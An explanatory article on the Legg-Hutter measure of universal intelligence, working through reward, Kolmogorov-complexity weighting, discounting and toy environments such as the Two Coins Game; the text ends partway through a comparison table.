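# Reward-maximising agents and the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

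## Agents, environments, reward and simplicity

The Legg-Hutter measure, also called universal intelligence, defines an agent's intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, developed it between 2005 and 2007. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a program, a robot, a dog or a person. The measure adds up the reward the agent would collect on average in each environment a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones. The use of reward rests on the claim that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can earn a lot of it only by learning how that environment works and planning with what it has learned.

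In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined decision theory, which describes how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities that govern its world, with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of predicting sequences from an unknown source. The result was an agent, now known as AIXI, that maximises reward without knowing its environment beforehand. Hutter also proposed an ordering of agents by intelligence, which Legg and Hutter turned into a number in a two-page sketch, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). They gave a derivation in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and the full account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), set the measure beside the theory of AIXI. The standard textbook is now *An Introduction to Universal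 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, which also covers approximations that run on real computers. The measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal definition of machine intelligence and identifies its main difficulty as the fact that it cannot be computed.

### The informal definition

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers. W. F. Dearborn had called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". For W. V. Bingham it was "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", and for Robert Sternberg "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain". Legg and Hutter found that many of the definitions shared the same features. An individual deals with something outside itself. The individual can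 succeed or fail, so there must be some goal, though the definitions don't specify which. And since the psychologists put so much weight on learning and new problems, the individual cannot know in advance everything it will meet. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence, that intelligence is measured by how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the rest of their theory builds on this definition.

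Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever those may be in a given machine. Their definition therefore names no particular faculty, and reasoning, memory and abstract thought matter only so far as they help the agent reach goals. They set aside Lewis Terman's definition, the "ability to carry on abstract thinking", because abstract thinking would then have to be defined.

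Legg and Hutter's definition also sets no limit on how much computation an agent can use. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares it with a definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who describes intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter require agents to act with insufficient knowledge but not with insufficient resources, so an agent that needs a billion years of computation for each move doesn't score lower because of it.

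None of this proves that the definition is right. Legg and Hutter argue mainly from ten definitions that they picked for their shared perspective, and a different ten might have yielded different features. They expected some researchers to object, and claimed only that their version was fairly mainstream and that it describes something worth wanting in a machine.

### The interaction loop

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter need an agent, an environment and a goal. The environment sends the agent an observation, which is ordinary information, and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the possible signals are "cold" with reward 0, "warm" with reward 1 and "hot" with reward 0.3.

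The record of everything exchanged so far is the history. With o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions, it runs o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃ and so on. Both parties are rules that take a history and return probabilities:

- The agent, π, gives the probability of each possible next action. For instance, π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃) is the probability that it takes action a₃ after that history.
- The environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, in the same way.

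Either rule may depend on the whole history, however long, whereas many textbook treatments assume that only the latest state matters. The framework also doesn't restrict what produces the agent's probabilities. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

Their running illustration is the Two Coins Game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. Whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment, and the observation is the number of heads. With fair coins the environment's probabilities are these:

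| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 (reward 1) | 1/2 (reward 0) | 1/4 (reward 0) | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 (reward 0) | 1/2 (reward 1) | 1/4 (reward 0) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 (reward 0) | 1/2 (reward 0) | 1/4 (reward 1) | 1/4 |

The best agent for this environment is very simple. It always guesses 1, whatever the history. But the player may not know that the coins are fair. If each lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32 per cent, so guessing 2 earns twice as much as guessing 1. (Guessing 2 becomes the better choice once the chance of heads passes two thirds.) An agent that counts the heads and changes its guess accordingly will do well with either pair of coins, unlike one that always guesses 1.

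### Why the goal comes as a reward

The agent has to get its goal from somewhere. The designer could build it in, but then each agent would only ever have one goal, and the definition covers multiple goals. Somebody could instead explain the goal in words, but most agents don't understand language well enough. Legg and Hutter point out that explanation fails even with a dog or a cat.

Dogs can be trained with treats, so Legg and Hutter add a channel with the simplest meaning they can think of, a reward signal that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Every agent then has the same fixed goal in a narrow sense, to get as much reward as possible, but the goal is open in a broader sense because nothing restricts what earns the reward. An agent could be rewarded for winning a game or solving a puzzle, just as a dog that only wants treats can learn many different tricks.

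The environment therefore determines both what happens and what counts as success. A second version of the Two Coins Game could use the same fair coins but pay the dollar for wrong guesses and nothing for right ones. This would be a different environment, even though the coins behave the same way. An agent that always guesses 1 would average only 50 cents a round, while guessing 0 or 2 would average 75. The agent isn't told which version it is in, so it has to work that out from the payments.

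A score based on reward does not show whether an agent failed because it could not solve the task or because it never found out what the task was. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem, which also arises in research on animals. When an animal fails a test that uses food as the reward, the experimenter cannot easily tell which of the two happened.

Having the environment give rewards is also somewhat artificial, since the universe does not reward anyone. Legg and Hutter say that the most accurate model would have three parts, an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they make the goal system part of the environment. They do not put it inside the agent, because an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum. It is also disputed whether a single number can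 represent every goal.

### Value: adding up the reward

An agent's success in one environment should depend on all the reward it collects, but one must also decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly learns to get 0.9 in every cycle. The second spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at cycle 1,000, so which agent is better depends on how long one is prepared to wait.

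The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γ to the power i, where γ is a little below 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and rewards much more than 20 cycles away hardly count. Legg and Hutter reject discounting for their purpose because any fixed horizon is too short for some task (looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess). They also want a single measure of intelligence, and each choice of γ would give a different one.

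So they put the condition on the environment instead. They admit only environments in which the total reward, over the whole infinite interaction, can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply the expected total:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

where E stands for the average over all the ways the interaction could go, each weighted by its probability.

The Two Coins Game as described breaks this condition, because a player who keeps winning a dollar in half the rounds will collect an unlimited amount. This can be fixed by shrinking the prize each round. If a correct guess in round k earns 2⁻ᵏ (a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on), the total cannot exceed 1. With fair coins, the value is then 1/2 for always guessing 1, 1/4 for always guessing 0, and 1/3 for guessing at random.

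The preference for early or late reward is now part of the environment, as Legg and Hutter say. If prizes halve each round, an agent that needs ten rounds to notice that the coins are biased has less than a thousandth of the total left to win. If the prize in round k were 1/(k(k+1)), which also adds up to 1, the same agent would still have one eleventh left. Both versions are admissible environments, and both count towards an agent's overall score.

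### Computable environments

The definition refers to a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter want the widest range that makes sense. They cannot include every possible rule μ, because there are uncountably many and most have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them. Most would also contain almost no structure for an agent to learn.

Legg and Hutter keep only the computable environments, those for which some program can take any history and calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward. This still leaves infinitely many, with no upper limit on their complexity. These environments can involve chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. No program can print in advance the sequence of heads and tails that a real coin will typically produce, but a very short program can state that heads has probability one half. The Two Coins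 Game therefore qualifies easily. Legg and Hutter add that nobody has shown a physical system to lie outside this set.

The sum over infinitely many environments has to stay finite, so the environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, which requires a way to measure simplicity.

### Program length as a measure of complexity

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by the length of computer programs, so they must first choose a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised mathematical computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run any program that any other Turing machine can run. Legg suggests thinking of an ordinary programming language on a real computer that has infinite memory and never breaks down. The universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths is called the reference machine. Choosing a different one changes the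 lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and stop. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes it as the length of the ultimately compressed version of a file. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny K because a program of a line or two can produce it by printing 0 a trillion times in a loop. If a string of a trillion digits has no pattern, such as one beginning 111010110000010, the shortest program that produces it is probably about as long as the string itself.

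Most strings are such strings, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ/1000 programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so more than 99.9 per cent of n-bit strings cannot be shortened by more than ten bits. A low K identifies the rare strings that have regularities.

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for strings, and an environment is a rule, so each environment is first given a number by a program that lists all the computable environments one after another. The complexity K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that number. The number's size would be a poor measure of complexity, as Legg explains, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is enormous but takes only a few symbols to describe, while a far smaller number made of 100 random bits takes about 100 bits.

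K's one serious defect is that no program can compute it for every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a short proof modelled on Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words" seems to define that number in nine words. Suppose a routine could compute K. Then one could write a program that goes through all strings in order, applies the routine to each, and prints the first one whose K is at least a million bits. This program consists of the routine, a short loop and the number one million. If it is, for example, 50,000 bits long, it has printed a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer routine does not avoid the contradiction, because doubling the threshold adds only about one bit to the program, so the threshold can always be made larger than the program's length.

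In practice, K is hard to find because some programs run for a very long time. A short program for x might exist, but if it has run for a year without output, there is in general no way to tell whether it will finish tomorrow or never. We can therefore only find upper limits on K. Any program that produces x sets such a limit, and a shorter one lowers it, but no general method shows when the limit equals K. Compression software gives rough upper limits. Anyone can write a short program for the Two Coins Game, which shows that the game is fairly simple but doesn't give its exact K.

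## Why earning reward in an unknown environment takes learning and planning

Legg and Hutter use reward to measure intelligence because they think an agent can earn much of it in an unfamiliar environment only by learning. They write that to succeed, the agent "must learn about the structure of the environment", and in particular what it has to do to get reward. Structure means the regularities that link actions and past events to later observations and rewards. In the Two Coins Game, it consists of the bias of the coins and the payout rule. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that the agent has to learn its goals in the same way.

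Legg and Hutter state this claim without proving it. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and its history is the only evidence it gets.
2. Environments differ in what they pay for, so behaviour that earns a lot in one may earn nothing in another.
3. An agent that does well in many environments must therefore act differently in different ones, which it can do only if its history changes its actions.
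4. In some environments the most profitable course starts with an action that pays little or nothing. To do well there, the agent must also plan, which means choosing an action for the later rewards it makes possible as well as for the next reward.

Learning here means only that the agent's history changes its actions in a way that earns more reward, which is less than most people mean by the word. Learning in this sense doesn't obviously require the agent to hold a description of its environment, though some theorems connect the two.

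### A choice between left and right

The smallest example of the argument has two environments and two actions. In environment A only "left" earns reward, and in environment B only "right" does. An agent's first action can earn 1/2, its second 1/4, and its k-th 2⁻ᵏ, so the maximum total reward is 1. Both environments count equally.

| Agent | Total in A | Total in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
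| Chooses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tries left, switches if it fails | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Knows the environment beforehand | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every agent that ignores its history averages exactly 1/2 across A and B. Suppose such an agent chooses left with probability p in round k. Its expected reward in that round is p × 2⁻ᵏ in A and (1 − p) × 2⁻ᵏ in B. These add up to 2⁻ᵏ whatever p is, so no pattern of lefts and rights can raise the average.

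The switching agent earns more because its second action depends on what its first one earned. Its average of 3/4 is the best possible for an agent that doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. Its first choice is a guess that earns 1/4 on average, and at most 1/2 is available from all the later rounds together. The agent misses the remaining 1/4 on average because it has to act once to find out which environment it is in.

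The speed of learning matters too. An agent that waits for two failures before it switches averages 5/8, and one that waits for ten averages barely more than 1/2. Legg and Hutter discuss speed when they ask whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They say that an agent with unlimited time might succeed just by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes little intelligence. They want to measure how quickly an agent learns, given the constraints of the problem. Their measure doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses, but an agent that needs less experience scores higher.

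Learning adds less to an agent's average reward when the agent has less to find out about its environment. If environment A had 99 per cent of the weight and B had 1 per cent, an agent that always chose left would average 0.99, and the switching agent would average 0.995.

### Why the past has to be a guide to the future

The argument relies on an unstated premise that past rewards are evidence of which actions will be rewarded next. This holds in A and B because the rewarded action never changes. When the premise doesn't hold, learning gives no advantage.

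To see this, stop the game after two rounds, so that the possible rewards are 1/2 and 1/4, and add two environments in which the paying action does change. There are then four environments, all with equal weight:

| Paying actions | Always left | Left, switching if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Left, right | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right, left | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

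Every other agent also averages 3/8. Left and right are equally likely to give reward in the second round whatever happens in the first, so there is nothing to learn. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems. They show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved one for a version of the Legg-Hutter measure built on finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory.

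Legg and Hutter had already replied to an earlier objection of this kind, saying that the standard theorems assume all environments count equally, whereas their own measure weights environments unequally. The reply works, but it means that learning raises average reward only if the weights favour environments where regularities last over those where they reverse.

### From random play to looking ahead

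Legg and Hutter illustrate the argument with a series of simple agents, each meant to be more intelligent than the one before:

- The random agent gives every action the same chance.
- The table agent records, for each pair of observation and action, the average reward that followed. It takes the action with the best average 90 per cent of the time and a random action 10 per cent of the time.
- The two-step memory agent does the same, but its table also covers the previous action, observation and reward.
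- The two-step lookahead agent has this longer memory and picks its action to maximise the sum of the next two rewards.

The random moves are a crude form of exploration, which means acting to find out how the environment works, even though this may earn less reward immediately. Without them, an agent whose first action earned a little reward might never try another.

Legg and Hutter say that the table agent will collect more reward than the random agent in almost all environments, because almost all contain some regularity it can use. They make similar claims for the other two agents, but only "in general". They don't prove any of these orderings, and they say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. Their example environments show why comparing even the simple agents requires some caution.

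#### The alternation environment

In the first of these environments, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each cycle, and its observation is always empty. The reward in cycle k is 2⁻ᵏ if the two preceding actions differed, and 0 if they were the same. The agent must act twice before it can earn anything, so the first possible reward is 1/8, in cycle 3. An agent that always alternates earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. An agent that chooses at random earns 1/8 on average, because it changes action half the time, and one that always repeats the same action earns nothing.

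Legg and Hutter introduce this environment to show that the table agent misses a simple regularity. The agent may even do worse than random play. Suppose it starts with up and then happens to choose down, which earns it 1/8. It records this reward under down, although it earned the reward by changing actions. The agent now prefers down and repeats it about 95 per cent of the time (90 per cent by preference, plus half of its random moves). Each repetition earns nothing and lowers the average for down, but that average stays above the zero average for up, so the agent keeps its preference. An occasional random up does little to help, since by then the rewards are small.

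Legg and Hutter don't say what the agent does when two actions look equally good, and whether it beats random play depends on this. If it breaks ties at random, its total is about 0.09, against 0.125 for random play. If it tries untested actions first, it nearly always gets the initial 1/8, and its total is about 0.13.

The table agent also fails to beat random play in many other environments, which matters because one exception would not refute a claim about almost all environments. The two agents tie in any environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. And since the table agent follows a simple program, an environment can run that program, work out which action the agent prefers, and reward only the other one. Even if the table agent won in almost all environments, it could still score lower overall, because a large loss in a heavily weighted environment can outweigh many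 small gains. The table agent plausibly scores higher than random play overall, but Legg and Hutter have not shown this.

The alternation environment requires memory. An agent that records rewards separately for each previous action can learn that down earns reward after up, and up after down. If it breaks ties at random, it averages about 0.14, only slightly better than random play, because most of the reward is gone by the time it has learned both halves of the rule.

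The two-step memory agent as Legg and Hutter define it would hardly manage even this. Its table also distinguishes histories by the exact size of past rewards, and in this environment the size changes every cycle. After a success the agent is always in a situation it has never seen before, so its table has no data on it. To learn the rule, the agent would have to treat a reward of 1/8 and a reward of 1/16 as the same kind of event, since learning from experience requires some way of deciding which differences to ignore.

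More memory can also lower an agent's reward. In environment A, where left is always rewarded, the table agent earns 0.65 if it breaks ties at random. An agent that keeps separate records for each previous action earns about 0.55, because it has to learn separately that left is rewarded after a left and after a right. Legg and Hutter argue that the agent with more memory can adapt to every regularity that the simpler one can. This is true given enough time, but their measure also counts the reward an agent loses while learning.

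#### The slide environment

The second environment requires planning. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns 2⁻ᵏ/16 in cycle k, or climb, which earns nothing. An agent at the top slides down whatever it does, which earns 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k. Resting forever earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. Alternately climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, more than five times as much.

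An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, because resting gives a small reward and climbing gives none. Legg and Hutter say that the table agent and the two-step memory agent both have this problem, apart from occasional random climbs. If an agent that prefers to rest moves at random 10 per cent of the time, it climbs on 5 per cent of its turns at the bottom and earns a total of about 0.08. Random play climbs on half of those turns and earns 0.225. The short-sighted agent is right about which action gives more reward in the next cycle, but by choosing that action it loses most of the reward it could have earned by acting at random.

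The lookahead agent adds up two rewards. Resting twice from cycle k earns about 0.09 × 2⁻ᵏ, and climbing and then sliding earns 0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ, so an agent with accurate estimates climbs. The observation is always empty, so the agent also needs its memory of what has just happened to tell whether it is at the top.

Looking two rewards ahead is enough for this slide but not for a taller one. If the ladder took two cycles to climb, climbing and sliding would still earn 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7, which is more than the 1/16 for resting. But an agent that looked only two rewards ahead would see only zeros on the ladder and stay at the bottom.

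### What exploration costs

In the left/right pair, one failed action is enough to identify the environment. Exploration usually takes longer to increase an agent's total reward. Legg and Hutter's explorer averages 0.2 per cycle for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 per cycle, while its rival earns a steady 0.9. When the explorer stops exploring, its total reward is 56 less than its rival's. It then gains only 0.1 on its rival per cycle, so it needs another 560 cycles to catch up.

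These figures assume that there is something better to find, which an agent already earning 0.9 doesn't know when it decides whether to explore. Suppose the interaction lasts 1,000 cycles, and an unsuccessful explorer goes back to earning 0.9. The agent then gives up 56 in reward by exploring and gains 92 if it succeeds, so exploring is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 61 per cent. Over 10,000 cycles the possible gain rises to 992, and a chance of 6 per cent is enough. Agents, even AIXI, can also misjudge these chances and never explore.

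Either agent can earn more, depending on how much the environment makes early and late rewards count. If an environment divides each payment by 1,000 and stops after 1,000 cycles, the explorer earns 0.936 and its rival 0.900. If it instead halves the payments with each cycle, the explorer earns about 0.2 and its rival 0.9.

### When high reward takes no learning

Some environments give high reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex one, with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is always at its maximum. An agent probably could not predict its next observation, but it would not need to, since every possible agent is optimal, including one that does nothing.

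A reward of 1 in every cycle would exceed the limit on total reward. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, rules out an environment of this type because its total reward is infinite. But an environment that gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k regardless of the agent's actions is within the limit, and every agent has a value of 1 in it. Legg and Hutter accept that even the random agent will have a high value in some environments. A high value in one environment is therefore evidence of learning only if agents that ignore their history do worse there.

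Legg and Hutter use this case to separate complexity from difficulty. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so an environment can be very complex and still be easy. They also note that an agent may do well with a false picture of its environment if the parts it gets wrong don't affect reward. If the Two Coins Game also showed the player a detailed film of the weather, the player could ignore the film and lose nothing, unless the weather affected the coins. Their statement that an agent must learn the structure of its environment is therefore too broad, because the argument supports it only for structure that affects reward.

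High reward also takes no learning if a designer has built in the right behaviour. Alexander proves that this is always possible for a single environment that involves no randomness. The designer can record the actions that any agent without randomness takes in the environment, then build a second agent that repeats them and ignores everything it observes. The environment responds to the same actions in the same way, so the second agent earns the same reward. Alexander concludes that no single environment of this kind can measure intelligence.

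Legg and Hutter's two example environments both fit this result. An agent can earn the maximum of 1/4 in the alternation environment by following the list up, down, up, down. The slide is even easier, because an agent that always chooses climb earns the full 1/3 without memory or planning. At the top its action makes no difference, so it slides down anyway. An agent needs to learn and plan in these environments only if it does not already know which actions to take.

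A fixed list may not be enough when the environment involves chance. For example, the environment could toss a coin at the start to decide whether left or right gives reward for the rest of the game. The averages are then the same as for the left/right pair, with 1/2 for any agent that ignores its history and 3/4 for the switching agent. But a designer who knew about the coin could build in the switching rule, just as the designer in Alexander's proof builds in the list.

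This is why the argument needs a wide range of environments. Alexander says that an agent which did well across all of them would need to have, "or appear to have", the ability to adapt and learn, since in some environments it isn't obvious what earns reward, and in others the goals change over time. The words "or appear to have" allow for an agent that succeeds with stored answers. In practice, built-in skill tends to be narrow. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

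## The universal intelligence formula

To score an agent across many environments, Legg and Hutter take its value in each one, multiply that value by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, and add up the results. They call the total the agent's universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

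Most of the formula matches the informal definition. V stands for the ability to achieve goals, and the sum covers the wide range of environments. But simplicity is not part of the informal definition, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) needs a separate justification. Legg and Hutter reached the formula through a series of choices, each of which they could have made differently, rather than proving it as a theorem.

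### Early and late reward

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter give an example in which which of two agents is better depends entirely on how early and late rewards are weighted. In each cycle the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. The other chooses 0 for the first 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent has the higher total until cycle 200. By cycle 5,000 the other agent leads by 4,900 to 2,500, but in the long run both average 1/2 per cycle.

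If we discount rewards by a factor γ per cycle, which agent is worth more depends on γ. Suppose we scale the totals so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1. The random agent is then worth about 0.5 for any γ. The other agent is worth about 0.006 if γ is 0.95 and about 0.90 if γ is 0.999.

The results differ because each γ has its own horizon, beyond which rewards hardly matter. Legg and Hutter put the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is 20 cycles for 0.95 and 1,000 for 0.999. (A reward of 1 in every cycle has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the same as that many undiscounted rewards.) An agent with γ at 0.95 prefers a reward of 0.01 now to a reward of 1 after 100 cycles, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. The horizon doesn't grow with experience, so after a million cycles the agent still looks about 20 cycles ahead.

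Legg and Hutter also considered a discount of 1/i², where i counts cycles from the start of the interaction. The horizon then grows as the agent gets older. At cycle k, the weights of all later cycles add up to about 1/k, and about half of that total belongs to the next k cycles. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age k don't usually plan much more than k years ahead. A drawback for scoring agents, which they don't mention, is that the first cycle carries about 61 per cent of the total weight, although in their framework the first reward arrives before the agent has done anything.

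Legg and Hutter dropped the 1/i² discount because their limit on total reward is simpler and more general. Discounting keeps the total finite and sets the preference between early and late reward. With the limit, the total is still finite, and the preference depends on how each environment gives out reward. One admissible environment could give a single reward of 1 when the agent opens a combination lock, whether that takes ten cycles or ten million. Another could reduce the reward by 5 per cent every cycle.

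Not all later authors have adopted this solution. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) restates the measure with γ in the sum, to make clear that the sum stays finite. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses one discount function for all environments. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) follows the original and leaves any discounting to the environments.

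Some critics told Legg and Hutter that a limit on total reward is unrealistic. A game such as chess can easily stay within the limit, but there seems to be no reason why the whole universe should. Legg and Hutter reply that the limit applies only to the goal system, which gives out the reward, and not to the universe. The goal system could stay within the limit by discounting the rewards it gives.

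This answers the objection, but it doesn't remove the choice between early and late reward. The ranking of the two agents in the 2006 example still depends on how quickly the payments shrink. The formula includes environments where payments shrink quickly and others where they shrink slowly, so an agent's overall score depends on how much weight each kind has. Legg and Hutter no longer have to choose γ, but program length determines these weights and so has a similar effect.

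### Which environments to include

Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments, most of which have no finite description. The formula could not assign them a weight anyway, because it calculates each environment's weight from K, which is undefined for an environment that no program can describe.

In an unpublished 2006 report, W. D. Smith proposed a narrower definition of intelligence that admits only problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets bigger. Legg and Hutter see practical reasons for this limit but no reason to make it part of a definition. They argue that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve some harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

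Hibbard would limit AI theory to finite environments, because infinite sets cause mathematical difficulties that he thinks are unnecessary in a finite universe. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. This maximum grows with the square of the universe's age, so a limit of 10¹²⁴ bits would remain valid for a trillion years. Hibbard's agents therefore model their environments with programs that have a fixed amount of memory and cannot run forever.

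With this restriction, an agent can find the most probable model of its history by a finite search. A program that just lists the observations so far always fits. Any longer program has a lower prior probability and cannot fit the history better, so the agent can ignore it. Legg and Hutter's objection to Smith has less force here, since nobody will ever meet an environment of more than 10¹²⁴ bits. But the practical gain is also small, because if the list is 300 bits long, the agent may have to check around 2³⁰⁰ programs, far more than any computer could.

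Other critics have said that computable environments are too narrow a range, because the physical universe may not be computable. Some argue this on philosophical grounds, such as the need for free will. Legg and Hutter answered in 2007 that no law of standard physics is uncomputable, where a law counts as computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of future events. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to compute, but they are not uncomputable in principle. A quantum computer may be faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer can calculate the same things given enough time.

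They add that if somebody discovered an uncomputable process, it would probably lead to a new model of computation, which could serve as the basis for a new version of the measure. Even without a new version, computable approximations would still describe the universe extremely accurately in a huge range of situations, because everything in physics so far is computable. An agent that did well in computable environments would therefore most likely still do well in the real one. This last argument is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on what physicists may discover.

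### Why the weights cannot be equal

A plain average is impossible, since infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity, and weights of zero would give every agent a score of zero.

Any weighting with a finite total must therefore favour some environments over others. In a loose sense, it must also favour simple ones. Only a finite number of environments have a complexity below any given limit, such as 100 bits, and as the limit rises, the total weight of the environments above it must shrink towards zero. But this doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall, or which of the simpler environments should count most.

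To decide this, Legg and Hutter consider the problem from the agent's side. The agent has seen some observations and wants to know what will happen next, but many hypotheses about its environment fit everything it has seen. The usual way to choose among them is to apply Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Intelligence tests reward people for choosing the simplest rule that fits the data. A typical question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10, because the k-th number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four numbers, and it gives 58 for the fifth. It equals 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), and the added part is zero for the first four values of k. Replacing the 2 in front of the brackets with another number changes the fifth number, so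 infinitely many answers fit the data. Test writers count 10 as correct because its rule is the simplest.

Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor correctly. It can do this by giving simpler environments more weight. For example, two environments might both show the agent 2, 4, 6, 8 and then reward it for predicting the next number, which is 10 in the first environment and 58 in the second. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the formula gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that predicts 10 earns the reward in the first environment, and missing it in the second barely lowers its score.

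Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, just as it halves the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. For a particular 10-bit program, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which ensures that these probabilities, and therefore the weights, add up to at most 1. Υ is therefore always between 0 and 1. The weights could not fall much more slowly, because the number of environments with a complexity of n bits grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

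*Tests of Machine Intelligence* describes a variant of the measure that reflects knowledge of our world. It replaces K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program for μ when the program can consult background knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. An environment that resembles the world described in D would need a shorter program and would therefore get more weight. The standard version has no such bias, though its weights still depend on the choice of reference machine.

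### When the intelligent choice is fatal

An agent can use Occam's razor correctly and still fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. He then does the same with the next note. After a few experiments, you will probably say yes every time. But you don't know that the man will shoot you if you say yes in round 13. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

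Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer in round 13, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. A measure based on this game alone would favour the dim player. Their measure avoids this by including other games, such as the same game without the gun.

To see how this works, let each note be worth 1/20, so that all twenty are worth 1. Compare a player who always says yes with one who says no only in round 13:

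| Game | Always yes | No in round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gun | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With the gun | 0.60 | 0.95 |

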